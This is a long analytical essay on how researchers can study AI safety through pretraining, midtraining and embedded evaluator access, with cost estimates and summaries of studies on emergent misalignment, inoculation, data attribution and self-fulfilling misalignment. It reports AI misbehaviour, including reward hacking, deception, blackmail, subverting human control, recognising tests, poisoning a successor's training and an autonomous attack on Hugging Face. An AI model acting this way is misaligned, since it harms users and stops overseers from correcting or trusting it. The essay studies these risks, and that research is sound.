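Earlier runs have the same problem. During its 8-billion-parameter run, Marin raised the batch size (the amount of text per training step) from about 4 million tokens to 12 million and then 16 million, which it had not planned to do. In the 32-billion-parameter run, it changed the batch size twice because the available hardware changed. These were sensible decisions for a team that wanted a good model from borrowed machines, but anyone who wanted to repeat either run with one alteration would have to reproduce each change at the right step.

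A suite of models removes some of the confounding, but how much depends on how the suite was built. Pythia's models were all trained on the same amount of text, so differences between small and large ones come from size. Over all stages of training, the smallest Olmicro model was trained on about 620 billion tokens and the largest on 5.27 trillion. If the largest behaves differently at the end, the cause could be its size or its more than eightfold larger amount of training text. Comparing checkpoints at equal token counts helps, although the models would then be at different points in their learning-rate schedules.

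Memorisation experiments can still work because the control can be part of the same run, and a public laboratory has already included one in a major model, Apertus. Marin could reserve a tenth of a percent of its next run for such experiments. In a run of 18 trillion tokens, that would be 18 billion tokens, more than 200 times what Wei and colleagues inserted. The main obstacle is staff time, though the experiments also pose some risk to the forecast.

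Questions about a model's general character cost more to answer. Training the 535-billion-parameter model again as a control would cost about another $6 million at H100 rental prices, which no laboratory is likely to spend on one safety question. Marin could instead branch from a late checkpoint and train two copies for 100 billion tokens, one with the payload and one without. By the same arithmetic, each branch would cost about $33,000. The chips would also have to hold the whole model, including the parts that are inactive for any given token. If the weights and training state take 12 bytes per parameter, they would need 6.4 terabytes, the entire memory of eighty H100s.

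Few outside groups could run the branches, even if they had the money for the computing. Marin already has the machines, the code and people who know how to restart the run. It could offer one pair of branches after each large model and let outsiders propose what goes into the treated copy. The main run would be safe, since a bad payload could spoil only the branch. Marin would still have to choose among the proposals and give up several days of computing it could have used for its next model.

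## The case for working from models that already exist

A research group can also download a strong open model that somebody else trained and branch from it by continuing training on altered data. Some researchers think this makes new community runs mostly unnecessary, because the group gets an answer sooner, and from a more capable system, than it would from a run of its own.

Geodesic Research came to this view after training models from scratch for its first paper, *Alignment Pretraining*. In a later appeal for seed money, it said it aimed to become the organisation responsible for securing pretraining. The UK government's AI Security Institute had given it about $500,000 worth of H100 computing for the first quarter of 2026, and Geodesic said it was limited by staff, not computing. At the October rental price, that sum would buy about nine more models like those in the first paper, but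 would not come close to paying for one large model.

In June 2026 Geodesic Research announced that it was moving away from full pretraining runs, which train a new model from scratch. Midtraining had worked in the first paper, and starting from released models would let the team use larger and more capable ones. Frontier laboratories had also told the team that they could adopt a change to midtraining more easily than a change to pretraining. This last reason matters particularly to Geodesic, which plans for powerful AI arriving soon and wants to hand its methods to the companies building it, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know where a behaviour comes from.

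Geodesic now mostly uses Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token. Nvidia pretrained it on 25 trillion tokens (*Nemotron 3 Super*, 2026). Geodesic considers it roughly as capable as o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, so it is well behind the best models of December 2026.

Geodesic plans to add midtraining and some fine-tuning, then train the model with agentic reinforcement learning on tasks that take many steps. The team suspects that long training of this kind causes much of the misalignment in frontier models, because it can reward a model for appearing to succeed or for taking actions nobody approved. They want to know whether good midtraining can protect a model against this. A model has to complete some of the tasks before there is anything to reward, so the small models from the first paper would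 probably have been of little use.

The computing power comes from Isambard, a British public supercomputer with about 5,000 of Nvidia's GH200 chips. Geodesic also has a grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving and plans to acquire an additional cluster.

### What an experiment costs

Pretraining Nemotron 3 Super took about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token, and cost roughly $4.3 million at the rates used for the earlier cost table. A complete experiment on the finished base model takes about 690 GH200-hours, or eleven hours on 64 chips, according to *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026), Geodesic's first large study with the new method. If a GH200 rents for about as much as an H100, the experiment costs $1,900, about a thirtieth of the price of training one 6.9-billion-parameter model from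 scratch.

A proposal on the funding site Manifund shows how expensive the other approach can be. The project would test whether safety training works better partway through pretraining than afterwards, using models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. It asks for about $773,000, mostly for 247,500 hours on H200 chips, because the team must resume and finish pretraining after each intervention. The same number of chip-hours would cover more than 350 of Geodesic's experiments on a model forty times the size of the larger one. But those experiments start from a finished model, so they could not test interventions partway through pretraining.

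### From checkpoint to comparison

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad behaviour, such as giving dangerous medical advice, can make it misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent this by preparing the model in advance with documents about AI systems that behave badly only in a special training mode. A token new to the model's vocabulary marked this mode. They hoped that if the model later learned bad behaviour in this mode, it would not show that behaviour elsewhere.

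The team began with the base version of Nemotron 3 Super. An earlier checkpoint might have been better, because models learn particularly well from data added during annealing, while the learning rate is falling. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) compared adding new data during annealing with fine-tuning a finished model. In their small models, fine-tuning needed between 2.8 and 9.9 times as much new data to reach the same result, depending on the subject. They ask developers to release the weights and optimiser state from before annealing.

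O'Brien and colleagues produced the documents by having one language model propose 500 bad behaviours for each topic and 100 types of document, such as chat logs and terminal sessions. A second model wrote and revised a draft for each combination, and a filter removed badly formed texts. About 300 million tokens of these documents made up half the training mixture. The other half was replay, which is text from Nvidia's corpus that the model had already been pretrained on. The team trained the model on the mixture by next-token prediction, as in ordinary pretraining.

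The team then fine-tuned each version of the model on the same 200,000 ordinary conversations, followed by the same 18,447 conversations in which an assistant gives harmful advice. For the prepared models, each harmful-advice conversation began with an instruction stating that they were in the special mode. The team tested these models without that instruction.

The model prepared with the widest range of documents gave risky advice in 21% of tests. A model that had received the same instructions but no midtraining did so in 49%. On six broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. But some of this improvement had little to do with safety. The team also prepared models with documents about harmless modes, including one in which the assistant relates every question to baking. These models improved by about 13 percentage points on the broader tests, compared with about 20 for the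 models prepared with documents about unsafe behaviour. Without the harmless versions, the team could easily have credited the whole change to what the documents said about safety.

Inoculation prompting, a simpler method that needs no midtraining, reduced risky advice more than midtraining did in this experiment and performed about as well on the broader tests. Developers using it explicitly instruct the model to be harmful during the harmful-advice training, then remove the instruction. Midtraining looked better when O'Brien and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward harmful advice. The best-prepared model stayed close to zero misbehaviour in every repeat of the run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one. However, that training rewarded single answers, so it was not yet the agentic test that Geodesic had announced.

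Because costs were low, the team could train nine versions, using between 10 million and 1.8 billion tokens of new documents. Misbehaviour was lowest at 300 million tokens and rose again with the largest amounts. A group with money for only one run might reasonably have chosen the largest amount and underestimated how well the method works. The settings also had to suit the model. Those that worked at 120 billion parameters were not consistently effective at 30 billion and gave mixed results at 550 billion.

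### What goes wrong without replay

Kyle O'Brien, the Geodesic study's first author, has written in online comments that safety researchers leave out replay surprisingly often, and then struggle with incoherent answers and catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it learns something new. These problems can ruin a safety experiment, since the treated model may score differently on a test of deception just because it has become incoherent.

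Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, demonstrated the problem with a very small model that learned four tasks in turn, including adding numbers and sorting digits. With ordinary training, its accuracy on each earlier task collapsed as it learned the next. When the researchers mixed in examples of the old tasks, which the model had generated itself, it forgot nothing. They write the quantity that training minimises as

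L = L(new) + λ L(replay)

L(new) is the prediction error on the new text, and λ sets the weight on the old text. L(replay) can be the ordinary prediction error on the old text, or the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities on that text have moved from those of the original model.

The choice of loss for replayed text matters when the original pretraining data are secret. Marek and colleagues trained a small Llama model, whose pretraining data Meta never released, to write code in a hardware design language, and replayed Ai2's public data as a substitute. Replaying the substitute with ordinary prediction error caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because the model was learning a second unfamiliar body of text. With the KL penalty, both the substitute and text generated by Llama itself almost eliminated forgetting.

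Replay also has limits, because a small model trained on an enormous amount of text may have no spare capacity, and then it can learn new material only by overwriting old material. Marek and colleagues saw this in a model trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter. Nemotron 3 Super was trained on about 200 tokens per stored parameter, so it probably has spare capacity. O'Brien and colleagues replayed only texts on formal logic, each about 2.3 times, and still found no catastrophic loss of general ability.

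Leaving out replay can also make the new material harder to learn. In Kotha and Liang's experiments with 150-million-parameter models, adding general web text during midtraining made the new data up to about twice as effective. A team that skips replay to save compute may therefore damage the model and teach it less of the new material.

### Experiments on Ai2's post-training

Researchers can also study later stages of training this way. Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, used the preference data Ai2 publishes for Olmo. Each example pairs a preferred answer to a prompt with a rejected one, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. A dataset of about 260,000 such pairs can teach a model things its makers never intended.

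In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict these lessons before training. They ran the answers through a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's internal activity into features, many of which match recognisable concepts. They predicted that features more active in preferred answers than in rejected ones would become more common after training. When they then trained the model, their predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how features changed across the whole dataset (R² = 0.9), and for 58% within particular kinds of prompt.

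The preference data had weakened the model's safeguards. In some pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request presented as fiction, and the rejected answer refused. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that correcting for such examples restored the refusals and kept the general improvement from training. The model also learned to offer web links on sensitive subjects, almost all of them invented, and to flatter people who asked nonsensical questions about physics. Goodfire could only partly reduce these two faults.

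An earlier study, Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, tested the cause more directly. During preference training, Olmo 2 7B had begun to comply with some harmful requests when they came with a formatting instruction such as a word limit. The researchers ranked all 378,000 preference pairs by how closely they matched this change, removed the top 30,000 and repeated the preference training from the checkpoint just before it. Harmful answers fell by 63%. Ranking the data took about 12 H100-hours, or $30. The researchers didn't have to pretrain a model, but they needed Ai2's data and that checkpoint. Leon Bergen of Goodfire told Ai2 that his team could change one component at a time and compare the result with the official models.

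Removing examples does not always work so well. The post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes similar tests that began from Olmo's midtraining checkpoint. One possible reason is that the model had already learned the behaviour by then. O'Brien's impression is that much of Olmo's midtraining data resembles the conversations later used for fine-tuning.

The way researchers add a behaviour can also affect their results. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) gave small Olmo models deliberate quirks, such as a habit of mentioning Italian food. It compared mixing the quirks into the normal preference data, at 1.2% to 2.4% of the total, with adding them by fine-tuning afterwards. The results of interpretability research depended strongly on which method was used. A behaviour added to a finished model may therefore be a poor stand-in for one that developed in normal training.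 Researchers can avoid this problem by mixing the behaviour into a normal training stage, but only if the developer has published that stage's data.

Funders have begun to support this kind of work. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service, for safety research on open-weight models. The suggested topics include emergent misalignment, reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task) and safeguards that survive further training. Even in cash, the largest grant would be slightly less than the cost of one of the models in *Alignment Pretraining*. Thinking Machines also suggests building classifiers that find hazardous material in training data. A grantee could build one and test it on fine-tuning data, but would need a newly pretrained model to learn what happens when the material is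 left out of pretraining.

### The limits of a borrowed model

Many developers release a model's weights but not its training data. Self-generated text can protect such a model from forgetting, but researchers can't use it to determine whether the model was trained on a particular document, which rules out many memorisation experiments. Nvidia is more open than most and publishes training data and recipes for Nemotron, but its guide to the reinforcement learning stage, *Stage 2*, warns that the public data are only a subset of what it used and that results will differ. Geodesic avoids this problem by doing its own post-training, but the result is less realistic because it used 200,000 conversations, while Nvidia used 7 million reasoning examples.

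A more basic difficulty is that researchers cannot withhold data from a model that has already been trained on it. Nemotron 3 Super's pretraining data run to June 2025, so they presumably include years of discussion about deceptive AI and many published safety tests. Geodesic can train the model on more documents to change how it responds to that material, but cannot find out how it would behave if the material had been left out. This may matter little to Geodesic, since O'Brien reports that in the first paper, adding positive material about AI improved alignment far more than filtering out discussion of AI. But that comparison used small models and simple tests, and it doesn't help researchers who want to study filtering.

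O'Brien and colleagues invented their token to avoid the associations that the model already had with existing words. This worked only partly. When they told the prepared model in ordinary English, without the token, that it was in "quarantine mode", it gave risky advice in 51% of tests instead of 21%. "Sandbox" and "simulation" had weaker effects in the same direction. The model may have connected these words with the special mode because of what it already knew about them. The wording "in … mode" also appeared in the training instructions and could explain some of the effect. Testing an unrelated word in the same phrase would help to separate the two explanations.

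The approach also depends on companies continuing to release base models. All three model sizes that Geodesic tested come from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family, and Nvidia also published the base checkpoint for the largest. Other developers share less. OpenAI, for example, released its open-weight gpt-oss models without base versions. If Nvidia stopped releasing base models, Geodesic could keep using the copies it has, but at the current pace of progress they would soon be too far behind the frontier for the research it wants to do.

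## The case for frontier-scale work, inside companies or in a public laboratory

The models that academics borrow trail the frontier, and the ones they train themselves trail it by much more. Some people in AI safety think this gap rules out most of the research that matters. They expect the worst behaviour to arise only in the most capable models, so they wouldn't expect to find it in a shared run at one, seven and thirty billion parameters.

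This view gained some support in 2026, when OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the details alarmed people in the field. A model with seven billion parameters could hardly have carried out such an attack, so testing one would not have revealed the problem.

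Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why outsiders learn too little from a finished model. The Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so no test of the final checkpoint could have caught it. A misaligned model might also do serious harm while only the company is using it, for example by poisoning its successor's training. Much depends on the company's practices, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. A capable model may also recognise a test and behave differently.

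Academics can't study a company's monitoring by training their own model, however large it is. The other points are weaker objections to a shared run. A facility could test checkpoints from throughout training and vary how many descriptions of safety tests appear in the training data. Whether the results would hold for a model a hundred times larger is an empirical question.

People who want frontier-scale work disagree about how outsiders should get access to it. Some want companies to open their models to outside researchers, while others want a public institution to build equally capable models.

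### Almost an employee

The usual argument for giving outsiders access is that companies cannot publish everything relevant to safety. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of this information could help malicious actors and some, including details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. If outsiders can see this material and publish their conclusions, the public learns something without the company releasing everything. Outsiders who hold no shares in the company may also be more willing to report bad news.

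Another argument is that outside researchers who have only the public models may fall behind just when their work matters most. AI now does a growing share of AI research, and companies use their best models internally before anyone else can.

Access can be partial, and some researchers use the term "partial insiders" for people who have some of an employee's privileges without being employees. One might be able to read the training data but have no say in when a model is released, while another might have computing time and unreleased models but no contact with the company's leadership. For research on pretraining, the most important privilege is write access, meaning permission to change the training data or code. Someone who can only read the data and test the checkpoints is still doing an observational study, though with far better records than the public has.

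### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. He wanted the evaluators to assess training processes as well as finished models, and compared their role to that of the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* described the planned access as comparable to that of the company's internal risk assessment teams.

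The first evaluators came from METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models. Six of its staff now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to redact some sensitive information. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

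An assessment of Anthropic that METR published on November 5 shows how much access inside a company can reveal. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but thought 1.3 or 3 times as fast was also possible.

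METR also guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI, but called this judgement substantially uncertain because other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Better records could narrow the uncertainty, but METR had no control with which to compare Anthropic's progress over the same months without AI. Researchers who compare released models also lack a control.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can check only part of the assessment. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. That is much better than silent censorship, but other research groups can't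 reanalyse the redacted evidence.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September. On November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each for a specific project.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether models try to subvert human control, whether training encourages this, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which give Apollo selected unreleased models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, records of training interventions, and computing for its own tests. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including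 evidence behind its conclusions, but it can't request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can sample checkpoints, read records of the model's attempts at tasks and choose its own experiments within that run. Goodfire will examine what happens inside models to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

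*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses to look for deception, manipulation and reward hacking after post-training. Transluce will get access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and will be able to read their unedited reasoning. It may publish results only on released models, and OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

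The restriction on internal models is a problem for supporters of access because the most serious risks may arise before release. Transluce can report its findings on an internal model to the board committee, but other scientists will not be able to use them.

Transluce itself says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access, and other researchers agree. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees OpenAI has not approved in advance.

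### Can any of them change a pretraining run?

None of these agreements appears to let an outsider alter a pretraining run. METR's work at OpenAI concerns reinforcement learning, and Transluce's concerns tests run after post-training. Apollo may come closest to studying interventions, because it can test checkpoints and see records of the changes OpenAI made during training. But OpenAI decided what to change and when, probably in response to problems it had already noticed, so comparing checkpoints before and after a change would be as inconclusive as it is for Marin's largest run.

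Goodfire's findings could lead OpenAI to train a model differently, but OpenAI would decide how, and it would be trying to make a better model rather than a clean comparison. To test whether something in training causes a behavior, Goodfire would need OpenAI to train two branches that differ only in that factor, as Marin could. A company could do this without giving outsiders free use of its systems, if it was willing to provide the compute and let them publish the result.

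Companies can also withdraw access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has there. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, since some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and it shares a research centre with some of them. A company can also narrow access before it begins, as the OpenAI agreements show. Altman promised employee-like access in September, but two months later Transluce had six weeks of access to a handful of models. Transluce can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will at least publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

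Even with permanent access, only the company's chosen visitors could repeat an experiment done inside OpenAI, while an outside group could repeat one from a fully open run, even if the model was much weaker. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that repeatable tests matter alongside access. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a related argument that the field cannot develop safety standards from judgements whose basis is hidden. For example, companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether their training simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

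A company can also admit only a limited number of evaluators, because it would have to screen each one and give them confidential information. It may find room for six, or perhaps a hundred, but a doctoral student with an unusual question about pretraining data is unlikely to be among them. That student can either use a smaller open model or not run the experiment.

### Baldi's telescope

Supporters of a public institution want academics to have their own models that match the companies'. Baldi proposes at least one national or international project to build the largest data and computing centre on Earth. Scientists would use it to train the most powerful models, study intelligence as a natural phenomenon and investigate safety. He compares it to the Large Hadron Collider and the James Webb Space Telescope, but expects it to cost at least ten times as much as either.

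GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly cost more than $100 million to train. Baldi puts the cost of the whole AI telescope at over $100 billion, and perhaps $1 trillion if it ran for one or two decades. An earlier version of the proposal, *The Need for New "AI Telescopes"*, called for only a multi-billion-dollar effort. Baldi notes in the later version that training costs seem to rise about tenfold with each generation of models, so even the larger budget might eventually be too small.

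Baldi thinks only the United States, China and Europe could lead such a project, possibly with help from other countries. Hundreds of permanent staff would work with thousands of academic laboratories, organised into large collaborations like those in physics. He says little about how they would choose which models to train, except that they would have to decide quickly.

Baldi also rejects proposals for small groups of universities to share computing centres with budgets of $10 million to $100 million, because he considers those budgets too small by a factor of at least a hundred. His objection would apply to a shared run only if the run were meant to match the most powerful models. Tice and colleagues measured the effect of a few billion tokens of stories about AI without needing to match those models.

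### A CERN for AI and a partnership of middle powers

Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, proposes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that companies and countries combine their efforts into one civilian project, so that nobody has to neglect safety to keep up with a rival. He calls it a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory that a group of countries built and run together.

The members of Brundage's proposed project would begin with secure chips and data centres. They would then work together on safety, scale AI well beyond human intelligence, and distribute versions of it around the world. The secure data centres would be expensive, as Brundage estimates that the largest private ones cost tens of billions of dollars. He wants the project to concentrate the technology but spread control over it. Governments and the public would help decide how the AI should behave and how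 much risk to accept, and randomly selected people might make some decisions. He admits that the project could become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy, and he is not certain that it is the right plan.

Brundage's proposal would let outside scientists study the internal workings of the most capable models, either on site or through specially designed interfaces, but somebody else would have trained those models. He also suggests testing whether the project could divide its technical secrets among separate groups, so that one leak would not reveal everything. Experimenters who could not see the pretraining recipe would have trouble ensuring that two runs differed in only one way.

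*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that "bridge powers", countries with considerable talent and computing but too little to keep up with the United States and China alone, develop frontier models together. The main aims are sovereignty, economic competitiveness and security. Safety matters to the plan partly because buyers want reliable AI and many leading researchers want to work on a responsible project.

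The blueprint projects that a single leading training run will cost about $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the cost of the cluster needed for one will rise from $5.7 billion to $20.6 billion. It extrapolates these figures from past growth and warns readers to interpret them with caution. Amodei had expected runs costing $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026.

The partnership would have a few core sites. Members would contribute money, computing, data or staff, and could receive licensing rights in proportion. Appointed leaders would run it under the oversight of member states, with enough independence to act quickly.

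The blueprint mentions pooled pretraining, in which countries would jointly fund one strong base model that each could adapt for its own uses. The training run would not be intended to carry experiments. The partnership might also license its models instead of releasing them openly, so outside researchers could not count on getting the checkpoints.

### The strongest model or a comparable pair

A laboratory that wants the strongest possible model should put nearly all its computing into one run and fix problems as they arise. But an experimenter wants the recipe to stay the same and, for many questions, would use half the computing for a control. If a public laboratory had promised governments a model as good as OpenAI's best, its director would find it hard to justify giving up that much computing, and the laboratory might have no more room for outside payloads than Marin had in its 535-billion-parameter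 run.

At the blueprint's prices, a matched pair of leading models would cost about $2.2 billion in 2026. One of those models would cost as much as roughly 170 pairs the size of Trinity Large, or 10,000 pairs the size of Tice and colleagues' models. A public frontier laboratory that spent everything on one model would have to leave many questions unanswered, even though nobody would want 10,000 small pairs.

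Branching from a late checkpoint would be cheaper. Two branches, each using 1% of the original run's compute, would cost about $22 million together, and the experiment would use a frontier model.

The laboratory could also train a pair of smaller models to study the effect of leaving material out from the beginning, which late branches cannot show. Two models the size of Trinity Large cost about $6.4 million, less than 1% of the cost of one leading run. A government willing to pay for frontier models could therefore afford a shared run as well, and researchers could start on the smaller models years before anyone had built the larger laboratory.

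## Which safety questions need a change to pretraining

A research group should train from scratch only when a cheaper branch from an existing model cannot answer its question. Whether a branch is enough usually depends on the control the experiment needs. A branch can provide that control when researchers want to test the effect of adding material, but not when they want to know how a model would behave if it had never trained on something.

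Safety questions fall into four groups: those that need training from scratch, those that midtraining can answer, those that need only inspection of existing data and checkpoints, and those about behaviour that arises in post-training. For the third group, anyone with the data and checkpoints of a fully open model can count how often a subject appears in the corpus, or find the point in training at which a behaviour emerged. The fourth group matters because some bad behaviour may come mainly from post-training, in which case changing the pretraining data would not test the main cause.

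### Documents about AIs that behave well or badly

Web text contains a lot about artificial intelligence, from novels about murderous computers to research papers on deceptive models. A base model learns from this text what an AI is likely to do. If someone then tells the model it is an AI assistant, it may behave like the AIs in those texts. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

Tice and colleagues tested the idea by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters and varying what the data contained about AI. One model trained on ordinary web text. For another, the team filtered out most discussion of AI and replaced it by repeating some of the remaining documents. The other two trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that described AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs misbehaved in one model's synthetic documents and behaved well in the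 other's, often after considering misbehaving.

The team then gave each model 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 had written from texts on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or secretly to the model's own goals. Articles and similar sources supplied 2,671 of the questions, and the synthetic documents covered situations like those. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and the team wrote no documents for them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

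| Training data | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Documents about misbehaving AIs had a small effect on the article questions and none on the textbook questions, so the evidence for self-fulfilling *misalignment* comes mostly from the filtered model.

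Post-training on 2.15 million example conversations and then 270,000 preference pairs narrowed the gaps but did not close them. When the team also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Oddly, the model that had trained on documents about misbehaving AIs ended up better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

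General ability fell slightly on average, from a mean score of 49% across seven benchmarks for the ordinary model to 45% for the one with good examples. But the score fell by 11 points on each of two benchmarks, one of school science questions and one of everyday physical reasoning. The team had the resources for only one run per condition, so nobody can tell how much of these drops is due to chance.

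### What a two-option question can measure

Random guessing on these questions would give 50%, so the ordinary base model's 45% may largely reflect the lack of a clear preference and doesn't show a strong tendency to misbehave. The drop to 9% does show a strong preference for the aligned action, but the test was close to the training material. For each article question, that material included about 2,800 synthetic documents in which an AI faced a similar situation and chose the aligned action. The textbook results show that the model learned more than the individual situations, but those questions used the same format and concerned the same kinds of risk.

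Training material less closely related to the test had less effect. Classic novels rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI companion improved the scores far less than the targeted documents did. Training on documents about well-behaved AIs also had little effect on a standard test of broad personality traits, though it lowered scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy. In a separate experiment, it did not prevent emergent misalignment after narrow harmful fine-tuning.

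Ai2's post-trained Olmo 3 7B, a model of similar size, chose the misaligned action on 15% of the article questions, close to the 13% for the model trained with good examples. Olmo 3 had far more training of every kind, so the comparison cannot isolate a cause, but it suggests that a developer might get much of the same benefit on this test without the special documents.

Tice and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. More realistic tests would have the model use tools over many steps, which their models could not do. They chose to use their computing to train several weak models on different data instead of one stronger model.

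### Adding the documents late

The same team also tested whether the documents had to be there from the start. It added them only during midtraining for some models and only after midtraining for others. For that second group, it used a further billion tokens of training, half of them synthetic documents and half replayed text.

Late documents about well-behaved AIs changed the base models more than early ones did. Misaligned choices on the article questions fell to 6% when the documents were added only in midtraining and to 1% when they were added only in the final billion tokens, compared with 9% when they were included throughout. After post-training, the rates were 24%, 15% and 13%, respectively. When the models were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the last two rates were both about 9%. The model trained on the documents throughout saw roughly ten times as many of them.

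A from-scratch run adds very little for this question. At the rates in the earlier cost table, training on the final billion tokens would take about 36 H100-hours, or $100, and midtraining on 50 billion tokens would cost about $5,000, while a full run costs about $55,000. Given this, Geodesic's later move away from full pretraining runs makes sense.

The documents about misbehaving AIs, however, had opposite effects depending on timing. When the team added them late, the post-trained models chose the misaligned action about 45% of the time, 10 points more than the ordinary model. When the documents ran throughout training, the rate was 27%, 8 points less than the ordinary model. Testing only late insertion would have given the wrong direction for the effect of training on them from the start. Each result comes from a single run, but together they are a good reason not to use midtraining to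 estimate how gloomy writing about AI has affected a model. The web's discussion of AI is spread through the whole of pretraining, so measuring its effect probably requires training from scratch.

### Attempts to repeat the result on larger models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a March 2026 test on a model about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs, trained another on the same amount about misbehaving ones, and gave a third copy neither set of documents. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

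On the original two-option questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, which tested for behaviors such as deception and blackmail, the two kinds of document mostly had similar effects. Both copies did as well as the untouched model or better. On agentic tasks, the average scores of all three were indistinguishable.

OpenAI suggests that the documents may help by making alignment more prominent to the model, whether the AIs in them behave well or badly. That would count against the theory of self-fulfilling misalignment, which predicts that the two sets of documents have opposite effects. But OpenAI did not mix in any ordinary text, and Kotha and Liang's experiments suggest that leaving it out can weaken what a model learns from new data. OpenAI also notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few and that the effects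 of documents added earlier might last longer.

Anthropic has had more success with documents written for a particular model. *Model spec midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model on texts that explain how it should behave and why, before fine-tuning it on examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning can generalise to different values, depending on the explanation in the documents. Anthropic reports that adding 41 million tokens of such documents improved on fine-tuning alone for every number of fine-tuning examples tested, from 1,250 to 80,000.

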